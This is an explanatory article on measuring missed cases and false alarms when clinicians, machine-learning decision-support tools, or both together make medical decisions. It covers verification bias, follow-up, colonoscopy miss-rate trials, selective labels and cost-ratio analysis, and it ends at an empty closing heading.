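# Measuring the safety of machine-learning decision support in medicine: machine-only, clinician-only and combined judgement, and the cost of missed cases

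## The three ways of deciding and the errors they make

Clinical decision support is software that gives doctors, nurses and other clinicians information about a particular patient while they are deciding what to do. Some of it is old and simple, such as a warning that two drugs interact. Other tools use machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from many past cases instead of following rules a programmer wrote. These tools estimate whether a patient has a disease, will soon have it, or needs a treatment, and in most settings a clinician then makes the final decision. To find out whether a tool makes patients safer, researchers compare the number of errors in the decisions clinicians make with it, the decisions they make without it, and the tool's output alone. The error that worries people most is the missed case, in which a patient who has the disease goes home without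 a diagnosis.

The eCQI Resource Center's *Clinical decision support (CDS)*, a US government page from October 2026, defines the field as "health information technology that helps care teams make better decisions". Read literally, this excludes tools that make decisions worse, which is a problem for measuring safety. A systematic review from 2026, *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, more carefully describes the system as "designed to assist" clinicians. The review covers only tools that learn from data and make predictions, so it leaves out if-then rules and programs that generate text.

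In breast screening, for example, a program analyses the X-ray images and scores how likely each examination is to show cancer. A radiologist looks at the images and the score, then decides whether to recall the woman for further tests.

A sepsis alert uses a hospital patient's electronic record to estimate their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program recalculates the risk as new measurements arrive and alerts a doctor or nurse when the risk passes a set level. Hundreds of US hospitals began using one such program, the Epic Sepsis Model, before anyone had evaluated it independently, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how these tools affect physicians' diagnoses.

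The last example is a language model that checks a clinician's notes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool of this kind used by Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Each time the clinician finishes an important field of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, and moves on, the software sends everything written so far to the model, which returns a colour. Green means no concerns. Yellow shows a ringing bell, which the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up about a safety-critical problem. The clinician must acknowledge it before continuing, but is free to disagree.

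### Why the tool's own accuracy is not enough

With any of these tools, there are three ways to reach a decision about a patient. In clinician-only judgement, a clinician decides without the machine. In machine-only judgement, the machine's output is the decision and no clinician takes part. In combined judgement, a clinician decides after seeing the machine's output. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) calls these human-alone, AI-alone and human-with-AI. It applies its method to judges setting bail, but the method also applies to a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug.

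Machine-only judgement is often hypothetical. Researchers treat the machine's outputs as if they were decisions and count how many would have been wrong. But it is also used in practice. Sánchez describes a program that looks for diabetic eye disease and gives its result without a specialist checking it.

When a developer reports that a tool is accurate, the figure normally refers to machine-only judgement. For most patients, however, a clinician sees the tool's output and then makes the decision. The clinician may disregard correct advice, which Ben-Michael and colleagues give as a reason why accurate recommendations can fail to improve decisions. The clinician may also follow wrong advice in a case that he or she would have got right unaided, an effect called automation bias. Or the tool may be right only about patients whom the clinician would have diagnosed anyway, in which case it adds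 nothing.

The number of alerts also matters. In live testing at Penda, Korom and colleagues saw that a tool that flags problems too readily soon produces so many alerts that clinicians may begin to ignore them. Conversely, a tool that is less accurate than its users might still help them if it catches the cases they tend to overlook. The combined result therefore has to be measured directly, because it can't be worked out from the separate accuracies of the machine and the clinician.

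### The two-by-two table

All the basic measures compare a decision with whether the patient actually has the condition. The clinician or machine either flags or clears the patient, so there are four possible results, two of them errors. A false negative, or missed case, is a patient who has the condition but is cleared. A false positive, or false alarm, is a patient who does not have the condition but is flagged. According to Cochrane's *What are diagnostic test accuracy reviews*, a guide from the international network that reviews medical evidence, tests produce both kinds of error even when people perform them correctly.

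The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for medical device manufacturers, *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), uses "condition" to mean any state of health that should prompt clinicians to start, change or stop a treatment. The reference standard is the best available method of establishing who has the condition, and its result is taken as the truth.

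Take an invented group of 10,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. Clinicians assess all of them without a machine, with these results:

| Clinician-only | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 (true positives) | 495 (false positives) | 575 |
| Cleared | 20 (false negatives) | 9,405 (true negatives) | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all patients assessed who have the condition, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the clinicians correctly identify, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom they correctly clear, here 9,405 out of 9,900, or 95%. Both measures are needed because sensitivity uses only the first column of the table and specificity only the second. A program that flagged every patient would have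 a sensitivity of 100% but would be useless, because it would not distinguish patients who have the condition from those who don't.

Predictive values are calculated along the rows of the same table and show how likely a patient's result is to be correct. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. In the example it is 80 out of 575, or about 14%, so roughly six out of seven alarms are false. The clinicians correctly clear 95% of healthy people, but there are 99 healthy people for every sick one, so the 5% they wrongly flag far outnumber the sick patients they catch. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared patients who are free of the disease, which here is 9,405 out of 9,425, or 99.8%. This figure is high mainly because the disease is rare. Clearing all 10,000 patients without examining them would still give 99%, while missing every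 case. Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, has the same weakness.

Predictive values also change with prevalence. Suppose the same clinicians, with the same sensitivity and specificity, move to a specialist clinic where 1,000 out of 10,000 patients have the disease. They find 800 cases and raise 450 false alarms, so the positive predictive value rises from 14% to 64% and the negative predictive value falls to 97.7%.

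That calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, but in practice they often vary. *Test accuracy and potential sources of bias in diagnostic test evaluation*, an article in the Medical Journal of Australia, points out that a clinic with more disease usually differs in other ways too, such as how severe the disease is when patients arrive. A sensitivity measured at one hospital may therefore not hold at another.

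Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold, the machine score above which a patient is flagged. A lower threshold catches more sick patients but causes more false alarms. The 90% sensitivity that a manufacturer quotes therefore applies to the tool at one chosen threshold. Clinicians have thresholds too, although they don't write them down. One radiologist recalls women for further tests on a faint suspicion, while another waits for something more definite.

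A threshold can even consist of words. At Penda, Korom and colleagues set the threshold for a red alert with written instructions and examples for the language model. They made sure that missing vital signs would trigger a red alert. The early version also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. Those alerts were not unreasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed the clinic's way of working too drastically, so the team chose a more lenient threshold. They accepted that the tool would not flag some real gaps so that clinicians would keep reading the alerts.

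### Two quantities called the false negative rate

In statistics, the false negative rate is the share of patients with the condition whom the clinician or machine misses. It equals one minus sensitivity, so it is 20% in the example. Some of the medical literature uses the same term for something else.

*National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Lee, Abraham and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for 458,175 screening examinations with a newer, three-dimensional form of mammography. Sensitivity was 87.4%, which means that the radiologists missed 126 of every 1,000 cancers. The false negative rate was much lower, at 0.8 per 1,000, because it is the number of missed cancers per 1,000 examinations, and in more than 99% of the examinations the woman had no cancer. This definition comes from the American College of Radiology's standard for mammography reports and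 is still in use. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Performance Measures*, with numbers from April 2026, lists the rate per 1,000 examinations next to sensitivity in percent.

European screening programmes have two similar measures. *Flemish breast cancer screening programme* defines the interval cancer rate as the number of interval cancers per 1,000 women screened. Interval cancers are, roughly, those diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. Programme sensitivity is the share of all cancers in the screened population that screening found.

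Someone who runs a screening programme needs the figure per 1,000 to know how many women will leave with false reassurance. But it is a misleading measure of how well anyone reads the images, because it rises and falls with prevalence. The invented clinicians above miss 2 patients per 1,000 in the first setting and 20 per 1,000 in the specialist clinic, although their false negative rate in the statistical sense is 20% in both. A programme could improve its figure per 1,000 just by inviting younger women, who are less likely to have cancer.

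The choice of measure matters less within one group of patients, because a way of deciding that misses half as many cases as another does so on either measure. But if 100 of 10,000 patients are sick and missed cases fall from 20 to 10, the improvement looks much smaller as a fall from 0.2% to 0.1% of all patients than as a fall from 20% to 10% of the sick.

### The three ways of deciding, side by side

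Suppose a machine assesses the same 10,000 patients, first alone and then as an adviser to the clinicians. The machine alone has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. The clinicians advised by the machine reach a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 94%.

| | Clinician-only | Machine-only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Specificity | 95% | 90% | 94% |
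| Cases found (of 100) | 80 | 90 | 85 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| False alarms | 495 | 990 | 594 |
| False negative rate (share of the sick) | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Missed cases per 1,000 patients | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Positive predictive value | 13.9% | 8.3% | 12.5% |

None of the three ways of deciding is best on both errors. The machine alone misses the fewest patients but raises twice as many false alarms as the clinicians alone, who raise the fewest false alarms but miss the most patients. Combined judgement falls between the two on both errors. This is plausible but not guaranteed, since combined judgement could in principle do better or worse than both.

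Clinicians alone make the fewest total errors, with 515 against 609 for combined judgement and 1,000 for the machine alone. The order reverses if only missed cases are counted. Compared with clinicians alone, combined judgement finds 5 more sick patients but raises 99 more false alarms. Moving from combined judgement to the machine alone finds another 5 but adds 396 false alarms. Whether either trade-off is worthwhile depends on the cost ratio, which is the number of false positives considered as bad as one false negative. Choosing that ratio requires a judgement about harm to patients that can't be derived from the error counts.

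The table also shows something that readers tend to miss in the percentages. The machine alone misses 10 patients and the combination misses 15. Even if all 10 of the machine's misses are among those 15, the clinicians saw the machine's output and still sent home at least 5 sick patients whom it would have flagged. A report could truthfully state that the tool reduced missed cases by a quarter, from 20 to 15, without mentioning those 5 patients.

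Missed cases are the hardest errors to count because people are least likely to notice them. A false alarm leads to further tests, which show that it was false. A patient whom the clinician or machine has cleared usually gets no further tests, and the disease may appear months later at another hospital, where nobody connects it with the earlier decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues discuss the general form of this difficulty, the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. Counting rules can also record a miss as a correct result. Under the definitions that Lee and colleagues use, a mammogram that a radiologist clears counts as a true negative if no cancer diagnosis follows within 12 months, even if a tumour was visible. Nor can clinicians rely on their own experience to notice a pattern of misses, because they get no alert when the tool misses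 a patient. Sánchez observes that they see alerts one patient at a time and so cannot judge how a tool performs across a population.

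## How missed cases are found

On the day of the decision, the records do not distinguish the 20 sick people whom the invented clinicians cleared from the 9,405 healthy ones. Researchers can count these missed cases only by learning later, from another source, who was ill. They can test everybody, wait for the disease to appear, search health records and disease registries, ask experts to review the case, or repeat the examination straight away. Each method overlooks some missed cases, and some also count cases that nobody could have caught at the time. A published false negative rate therefore depends partly on how thoroughly the researchers looked for missed cases.

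### Testing everyone

The most direct method is to give every patient the reference standard, whatever the clinician or machine decided. Macpherson, Kik and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software*, did this with 483 South African adults living with someone who had drug-resistant tuberculosis. Three computer programs scored each person's chest X-ray. A routine check would then have relied on a single sputum sample, coughed up without help, but the researchers asked everyone, with or without symptoms, for two or three more. The routine sample revealed 7 cases of tuberculosis, and the full set revealed 23.

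One of the programs, qXR, had a sensitivity of 72% against the routine sample, with 2 people missed, and 57% against the full set, with 10 missed. The other two programs had almost the same sensitivity against both standards, but their missed cases rose from 2 to 7 and from 1 to 3. A weak reference standard also makes correct alarms look false. Among people whom the programs flagged but whose routine sample was negative, 30–35% later received a diagnosis of tuberculosis, either from the extra samples or during several years of follow-up. Some of those diagnosed years later may have caught it after the X-ray.

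Even an invasive test can be a poor reference standard. *Investigating the prostate specific antigen, body mass index and age relationship* cites a study of cadavers in which a 12-needle biopsy found only 36–53% of all prostate cancers, though it found 80% of those large or aggressive enough to matter clinically. If the reference standard and the tool miss the same cases, those cases are not counted as missed, and the tool's measured sensitivity is too high.

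One response is latent class analysis, which treats no test as the truth. It takes the results of several imperfect tests and estimates, from the pattern of agreement between them, how many people are ill and how accurate each test is. These estimates depend on what the analyst assumes about errors the tests share. In *Simultaneous alleviation of verification and reference standard biases*, Keter, Vanobberghen and colleagues (2024) had to allow for two laboratory tests that tend to fail together when used on the same sputum sample.

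Many conditions have no decisive test, so a panel of experts reads the images or the patient's chart and decides the diagnosis. A chart contains only what somebody wrote down, so if the clinician never asked about a symptom, the panel can't see it and will tend to count too few misses. A panel that knows what later happened to the patient can count too many, because a faint shadow looks obvious to someone who knows that a tumour grew there.

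Experts may also judge something different from what laboratory tests measure. *Beyond overall accuracy*, a 2026 review of X-ray software for tuberculosis, describes a study of migrants in which one program ranked first when laboratory tests defined the disease, and another ranked first when experts' readings of the X-rays defined an abnormality.

### Testing only the people who look ill

Giving every patient the reference standard is expensive, so it usually goes to the flagged patients and only a minority of the cleared ones. Statisticians call the resulting distortion in measured accuracy verification bias.

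Suppose that, in the clinician-only row of the example, all 575 flagged patients have the definitive test but only 10% of the 9,425 cleared patients do. If that 10% is typical of the rest, the test finds 2 of the 20 missed cases. A researcher who uses only the tested patients counts 82 people with the disease, 80 of whom the clinicians flagged, and reports a sensitivity of 80/82, or 98%, when the true figure is 80%. The researcher also underestimates specificity, at about 66% instead of 95%, because the tested group includes all 495 false alarms but only about 940 of the 9,405 people whom the clinicians correctly cleared.

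The standard correction weights each tested patient by the number of similar patients they represent. One in ten cleared patients had the test, so each miss found counts as ten, and the two misses found become 2/0.1 = 20. Sensitivity is then 80/(80 + 20), or 80%, which is the true value.

This works only if, among the cleared patients, being tested is unrelated to having the disease, an assumption statisticians call "missing at random". It fails if doctors test the cleared patients who keep coming back with symptoms. Suppose the tested 10% includes 8 of the 20 misses. Weighting counts them as 80, and the corrected sensitivity falls to 80/160, or 50%. The uncorrected figure is 80/88, or 91%, so the correction replaces an estimate that is too high with one that is much too low. Researchers can avoid this by choosing at random which cleared patients to test.

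Random choice doesn't solve the problem of small numbers. With 20 misses and a one-in-ten chance of testing each, luck has a large effect on the result:

| Misses that surface | Estimated misses after weighting | Corrected sensitivity | Chance of this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 12% |
| 1 | 10 | 89% | 27% |
| 2 | 20 | 80% | 29% |
| 3 | 30 | 73% | 19% |
| 4 | 40 | 67% | 9% |

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show how serious this is for screening, where few cleared patients have the definitive test and few of those turn out to be ill. In their hypothetical study of 500 patients, changing one patient's biopsy result raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. They also cite a real study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer. It reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%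 because it found no false negatives among the women who had the definitive examination. A single false negative would have lowered that figure to 70%.

Partial verification bias can arise when only some people get the test that confirms disease. It is still common, according to Arifin and Yusof (2025) in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*. For example, Keter and colleagues analysed a tuberculosis survey of 9,869 people. Only those with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray, about 65%, qualified for a sputum test, and more than a fifth of those never had one. Analysts can leave the untested people out, count them as healthy, or estimate their likely results from what the survey recorded about them.

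In simulations by Keter and colleagues, leaving out people who did not qualify for tuberculosis testing gave biased estimates. Counting them as healthy was acceptable only when fewer than 3% of the population had the disease, and the simulations assumed that it was very rare among these untested people. A safety study needs to establish whether that assumption is true. *Beyond overall accuracy* describes a survey in Lesotho in which estimated prevalence ranged from 0.83% to 2.72% depending on how the analysts treated untested people.

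### Waiting for the disease to appear

Follow-up needs no extra tests. Researchers wait, and if a cleared patient is later diagnosed with the disease, they count the case as missed. Choosing how long to wait is difficult because the false negative rate will be too low if they stop before some missed cases cause symptoms, and too high if they wait long enough to count disease that began after the decision.

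The way missed cases are found can greatly change the measured sensitivity. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that one mammography program had a sensitivity of 91.3% counting only the cancers that screening had found, and 54.1% after following the women for 39 months. The higher figure leaves out every cancer that the radiologists missed, while the lower one probably includes some that no one could have seen on the original images.

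A more sensitive scan at the start of a study can sometimes help to separate missed disease from new disease. *PET–CT benchmarked detection and 5-year progression of asymptomatic tuberculosis* covers people who had no symptoms when they joined the study. Of the 18 diagnosed with tuberculosis over the next five years, 14 already had signs of active or inactive tuberculosis on a detailed scan at the outset. Because some of these signs were of inactive disease, it is hard to say that a clinician who cleared a patient with such signs was wrong.

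In cancer screening, the usual measure based on follow-up is the number of interval cancers. These matter to patients because they have usually grown large enough to cause symptoms between screens. They also help researchers compare two ways of deciding. If researchers assign women at random, new fast-growing cancers should be about equally common in both groups, so a difference in interval cancers reflects a difference in misses. MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of machine-supported mammography, therefore used them as its main outcome.

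The number of interval cancers is not an accurate count of misses, however, because it includes tumours that were not there at the time of the screen and leaves out slow-growing tumours that the radiologist missed but the next screen caught. Those tumours are then counted as successes of screening. The number also depends on the screening interval. British women wait three years between screens, so a missed cancer has more time to cause symptoms than it would in a country that screens every year.

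Researchers often lose touch with patients during follow-up, so they link participants to a cancer registry or to health records. Macpherson and colleagues re-examined only 64% of their participants two to three years later. The provincial health database had information on 97%, and it was the source for 21 of the 38 tuberculosis cases found during follow-up. Linkage still misses people who have moved to another region, whose records don't match, or whose disease was never diagnosed. Researchers who don't account for these people count them all as correctly cleared, which makes the false negative rate too low.

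### Examining the patient twice

Colonoscopy allows a more direct measurement. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer, and removes each one found. If a second examination follows immediately, any adenoma found then must have been present during the first and missed. The adenoma miss rate is the number of adenomas found on the second examination divided by the total number found across the two examinations.

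Wallace, Sharma and colleagues, in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Miss Rate of Colorectal Neoplasia* (2022), used this design to test a program that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The 230 patients, at eight centres in Italy, the UK and the US, each had two colonoscopies on the same day, one with the program and one without, in random order. The first examination missed 38 of 246 adenomas (15.5%) when it was done with the program and 80 of 247 (32.4%) when it was done without. The program helped most with small or flat growths, which are easy to overlook.

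Even here the count is too low, because an adenoma missed on both examinations is never counted. The design also slightly overstates the machine's benefit. For example, an unaided examination might find 70% of 100 adenomas and an aided one 85%, with a miss on the first examination making a miss on the second no more likely. If the aided examination comes first, it leaves 15 adenomas, of which the unaided one finds 10.5 on average, giving a miss rate of 10.5/95.5, or 11%. If the unaided examination comes first, it leaves 30, of which the aided one finds 25.5, giving 27%. The true rates are 15% and 30%, so both estimates are too low, but the aided one is further off. As a result, a true halving of misses looks like a fall of about 60%.

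Earlier trials had similar results. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* lists a Chinese trial from 2020 with miss rates of 13.9% with a program and 40.0% without, and a Japanese trial from 2021 with rates of 13.8% and 36.7%. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of back-to-back trials, in which the pooled miss rate fell from 35.3% to 16.1% with a program. *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy* (Downes, Dadswell and colleagues, 2026), a review for the British body that assesses health technology, analysed each product separately. For the five products with data, miss rates with the program were 0.43 to 0.66 times those without it, though one product's result could have been due to chance.

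A later trial found no benefit. Davila-Piñón, Díez Martín and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Evaluation of PolyDeep, A Computer-Aided Detection System*, examined 240 patients in Spain and found a miss rate of 21.3% with the program and 18.1% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. They had planned the trial assuming that unaided doctors would miss 30%, but their doctors were experienced screening specialists, so the program had fewer misses to prevent.

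The design may also have affected the result. The same doctor performed both examinations and could miss the same thing twice, and doctors who know that a second look is coming may take less care over the first. They also knew whether the program was on, and Davila-Piñón and colleagues suggest that some may have felt in competition with it. The evidence that these programs reduce misses is still fairly strong, but the size of the benefit seems to depend on how much the doctors miss without them.

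### When treatment prevents the predicted event

All these methods depend on the disease still being present when researchers look for it. But when a tool predicts a future event, the clinician's response can prevent that event. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives the example of a program that warns that a patient with sepsis will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. The clinicians give fluids and a steroid, and the patient's blood pressure holds. The alert was correct, but it counts as a false alarm because the record shows no event after it.

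This also distorts the false negative rate. Suppose 100 patients are heading for such a crisis, the program flags 80 of them, and treatment prevents the crisis in 40 of those. The record then shows 60 crises, 40 of them preceded by an alert. Measured sensitivity falls from 80% to 67%, and the false negative rate rises from 20% to 33%, although the program missed the same 20 patients. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* reproduces this effect in a simulation with a published hospital model. As treatment after alerts became more frequent and more effective, the model's measured accuracy fell sharply, though its predictions had not changed. A hospital could therefore abandon a useful tool.

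Looking only at untreated patients biases the estimate of a program's accuracy, since clinicians usually leave patients untreated because they seem less ill. Weighting can sometimes correct this, but only if some patients at every level of risk go untreated. Where a hospital treats everyone above a fixed score, there are no untreated high-risk patients to weight. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, explain that a randomised trial can provide them. Chance alone decides who is in the untreated control group, so the outcomes there show what would have happened without treatment, and the estimate of the program's accuracy in that group is unbiased. They also propose reweighting the treated group so that its data can contribute. Randomisation is feasible for a follow-up phone call after discharge, one of their examples, but it would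 be unethical to withhold fluids from patients with sepsis.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) proves that a model can harm patients and still appear accurate. If a model predicts that a patient will do badly with or without treatment, and doctors withhold treatment for that reason, the prediction counts as correct when the patient dies.

### When the decision determines whose outcome anyone sees

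Verification bias is the medical form of the selective labels problem, in which a decision about a case determines whether its true answer, or "label", is observed. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives the example of bail, where only defendants whom a judge releases can be re-arrested. In medicine, when a doctor doesn't order a test, no diagnosis is recorded.

The problem affects how researchers build a tool as well as how they test it. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a program that learns from such records estimates how likely the disease is in a person whom a human already suspected of having it, rather than in people generally.

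Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, show that programs trained only on tested patients can fail on untested ones. They trained three programs to read electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from emergency patients whose doctors had sent them for an invasive test of the heart's arteries. The programs learned to predict which patients would go on to have a blocked artery treated. Schubert and colleagues measured performance as the chance that a program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Performance was 0.74 to 0.77 among tested patients. Among the far more numerous untested patients, it was 0.38 to 0.48 for predicting a heart attack, death or similar event within 30 days, meaning that patients with higher scores tended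 to be at lower risk.

Their explanation is that a patient with a normal recording gets the invasive test only if something else worries the doctor, such as severe pain or a blood result. These patients often have heart disease that doesn't show on the recording. So among tested patients a normal-looking recording can go with disease, and the program learns to treat it as a warning sign, even though it is reassuring in untested patients.

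A program trained only on unstable angina, a condition that often leaves the recording normal, ranked untested patients in almost the reverse order of their risk. Of those with the lowest tenth of scores, 34.3% had a serious event within 30 days, compared with 5.7% of those with the highest tenth. Such an event is only a stand-in for a missed diagnosis and can have other causes. But programs trained on kinds of heart attack that show up more clearly on the recording ranked the same patients in the right order, so the choice of outcome can't fully explain the reversal.

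In simulations by Schubert and colleagues, weights based only on the recording did not correct the reversed ranking. Weights based on everything that influenced the doctor's decision to test did correct it, but hospital records rarely contain all of that information. Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid part of this problem by randomising whether the decision-maker sees the machine's output.

### Cancers that would never have caused harm

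Some cancers grow so slowly that the patient would have died of something else without ever noticing them. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis. The diagnosis is correct because the cells are cancerous, but the patient gains nothing and may suffer from the treatment. No one can tell whether an individual patient has been overdiagnosed.

Overdiagnosis makes a tool look safer than it is whenever researchers rely on follow-up. They count a harmless cancer if someone finds it, but not if everyone overlooks it, because it never causes symptoms. Suppose a machine leads the clinicians in the example to find 25 more cancers, all harmless. Their sensitivity rises from 80% to 84% (105 of 125 known cancers), although they still miss the same 20 dangerous cancers.

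Testing everyone has the opposite effect, because it finds harmless cancers that the tool did not flag, and these are counted as misses. *Getting It Right*, an article on clinical trials, describes a prostate cancer prevention trial that offered all of its nearly 19,000 participants a biopsy after seven years. In the placebo group, more than half of the men found to have cancer had normal blood tests and physical examinations throughout the trial. By the usual definition these were all false negatives, but many of the men might never have needed a diagnosis.

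Researchers can reduce the problem by counting aggressive or advanced cancers separately, or by relying on interval cancers, since an undetected harmless tumour rarely becomes an interval cancer. Colonoscopy poses a similar problem, because most adenomas never turn into cancer and the programs are best at finding small ones. Researchers would need to test whether patients examined with the machine later develop fewer bowel cancers. Downes and colleagues looked for evidence on later cancers and deaths, but found none for any of the products they reviewed.

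## Weighing a missed case against a false alarm

After counting the errors, researchers must decide how much each kind matters. They do this by choosing a cost ratio, the number of false alarms they consider as bad as one missed case. "Cost" here covers every kind of harm, including anxiety, complications, early death and expense.

### Expected cost

Expected cost is the average harm per patient from both kinds of error:

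expected cost = (cost of a miss × prevalence × false negative rate) + (cost of a false alarm × share of patients who are healthy × false positive rate)

The false positive rate is one minus specificity. If a false alarm costs 1 unit, a miss costs k units, where k is the cost ratio. In the running example, the expected cost per patient for the clinicians alone is k × 0.01 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.99 × 0.05, or 20k + 495 units for all 10,000 patients.

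Missed cases make up more than half of that total only if k is above 495/20, or about 25. In general, missed cases outweigh false alarms when k is higher than the number of false alarms per missed case. If a doctor considers one miss as bad as 10 false alarms, then false alarms do 71% of the harm in this example.

The same calculation can be applied to breast screening in Australia, using approximate figures from *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Pearce, Carter and colleagues, 2025). Of every 10,000 women screened, the programme recalls 500, of whom 60 have cancer, leaving 440 false alarms. Another 8 or 9 women are diagnosed with interval cancers within two years. Even if all of those were misses, they would outweigh the false alarms only if each miss counted for more than about 50 false alarms.

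In the example, the expected cost is 15k + 594 for combined judgement and 10k + 990 for the machine alone, where k is the cost of a missed case relative to a false alarm. Combined judgement produces 5 fewer misses and 99 more false alarms than clinicians alone, so it is better when k exceeds 99/5, or 19.8. The machine alone produces 5 fewer misses and 396 more false alarms than combined judgement, so it is better than combined judgement when k exceeds 396/5, or 79.2.

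| Cost ratio | Clinician-only | Combined | Machine-only | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 515 | 609 | 1,000 | Clinician-only |
| 10 | 695 | 744 | 1,090 | Clinician-only |
| 50 | 1,495 | 1,344 | 1,490 | Combined |
| 100 | 2,495 | 2,094 | 1,990 | Machine-only |

Two other options need no clinician or machine. Clearing everyone costs 100k, which is the lowest cost if the ratio k is below 6.2. Flagging everyone costs 9,900, which is the lowest if k is above 891.

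These boundaries change with prevalence. In the specialist clinic, where 10% of patients have the disease, combined judgement is best at cost ratios between 1.8 and 7.2, and the machine alone is better above that. So at a cost ratio of 10, clinicians should decide alone in the first setting and the machine should decide alone in the clinic, although sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. For this reason Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reject rules such as "at least 90% sensitivity". Such a rule can lead to very different thresholds depending on specificity and prevalence, which imply very different views of how bad a miss is.

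Researchers who avoid choosing a cost ratio usually use one anyway. Overall accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm equally, so its cost ratio is 1, and in the example it favours the clinicians alone. Another common measure, the Youden index, is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Its cost ratio is the number of healthy patients for each sick one, which is 99 in the example, and it favours the machine alone. Van Calster and colleagues point out that sensitivity and specificity are almost never equally important in medicine.

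### The treatment threshold

The cost ratio, k, also determines what to do for a single patient. Suppose a patient has the disease with probability p. Flagging does harm only if the patient is healthy, so the expected harm is (1 − p) × 1. Clearing does harm only if the patient is sick, so the expected harm is p × k. The two are equal when p = 1/(1 + k). This is the treatment threshold, the lowest risk at which acting is worthwhile. A cost ratio of 9 gives a threshold of 10%, and a ratio of 99 gives 1%.

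*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) derives the threshold from the value of all four possible results. The harm of a miss is the difference between how a sick patient fares when flagged and when cleared, so missing a deadly disease does little harm if no treatment helps. Likewise, the harm of a false alarm is the difference between how a healthy patient fares when flagged and when cleared.

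Treatment thresholds work only if the machine's scores are accurate probabilities, so that about 10% of patients given a 10% risk have the disease. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine dividing all of a model's risk estimates by 10. The model would still rank patients in the same order, but a man with a 40% risk of aggressive prostate cancer would hear that his risk was 4% and might refuse a biopsy.

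Real models can have a milder form of this fault. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women about to have surgery. There were 23% more malignant tumours than the model had predicted. At a threshold of 10%, the model correctly flagged 414 women, missed 20 and raised 164 false alarms. That threshold treats one miss as being as harmful as 9 false alarms, so the 20 misses were equivalent to 180 false alarms, and the two kinds of error did almost equal harm. Misses made up a much larger share of the harm than they would in screening at the same ratio, because nearly half the women had cancer.

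### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit uses the treatment threshold to put cases found and false alarms on one scale. With N patients and a threshold t, it is:

net benefit = true positives/N − (false positives/N) × t/(1 − t)

The last factor equals 1/k, so at a threshold of 10%, each false alarm cancels one ninth of the benefit of finding one case. The table shows net benefit per 10,000 patients for the running example.

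| Treatment threshold | Cost ratio | Clinician-only | Combined | Machine-only | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 25.0 | 19.0 | −20.0 | −1,000 |
| 2% | 49 | 69.9 | 72.9 | 69.8 | −102 |
| 1% | 99 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 0 |

The clinicians' net benefit of 25.0 means that they do as much good as finding 25 sick patients with no false alarms. The machine's net benefit of −20.0 means that, at a threshold of 10%, letting it decide is worse than assessing nobody. Net benefit always ranks the options in the same order as expected cost, because it equals the number of sick patients minus (expected cost ÷ k).

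In *Decision curve analysis* (2006), Vickers and Elkin proposed plotting net benefit against the treatment threshold. Each option has its own curve, including flagging everyone and flagging nobody. Flagging nobody always has a net benefit of zero. The graph requires only the data used to test the model.

In the example, flagging everyone is best up to a threshold of 0.1%, the machine alone from 0.1% to 1.2%, combined judgement from 1.2% to 4.8%, clinicians alone from 4.8% to 13.9%, and flagging nobody above 13.9%. The last boundary is the clinicians' positive predictive value, because someone who would act only on a higher risk than that has no reason to act on the clinicians' alarms.

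Doctors don't have to agree on one threshold to use the graph. If all reasonable thresholds lay between 2% and 4%, combined judgement would be the best choice for everyone. If they ranged from 1% to 10%, the best choice would depend on whose values set the threshold.

### Where cost ratios come from

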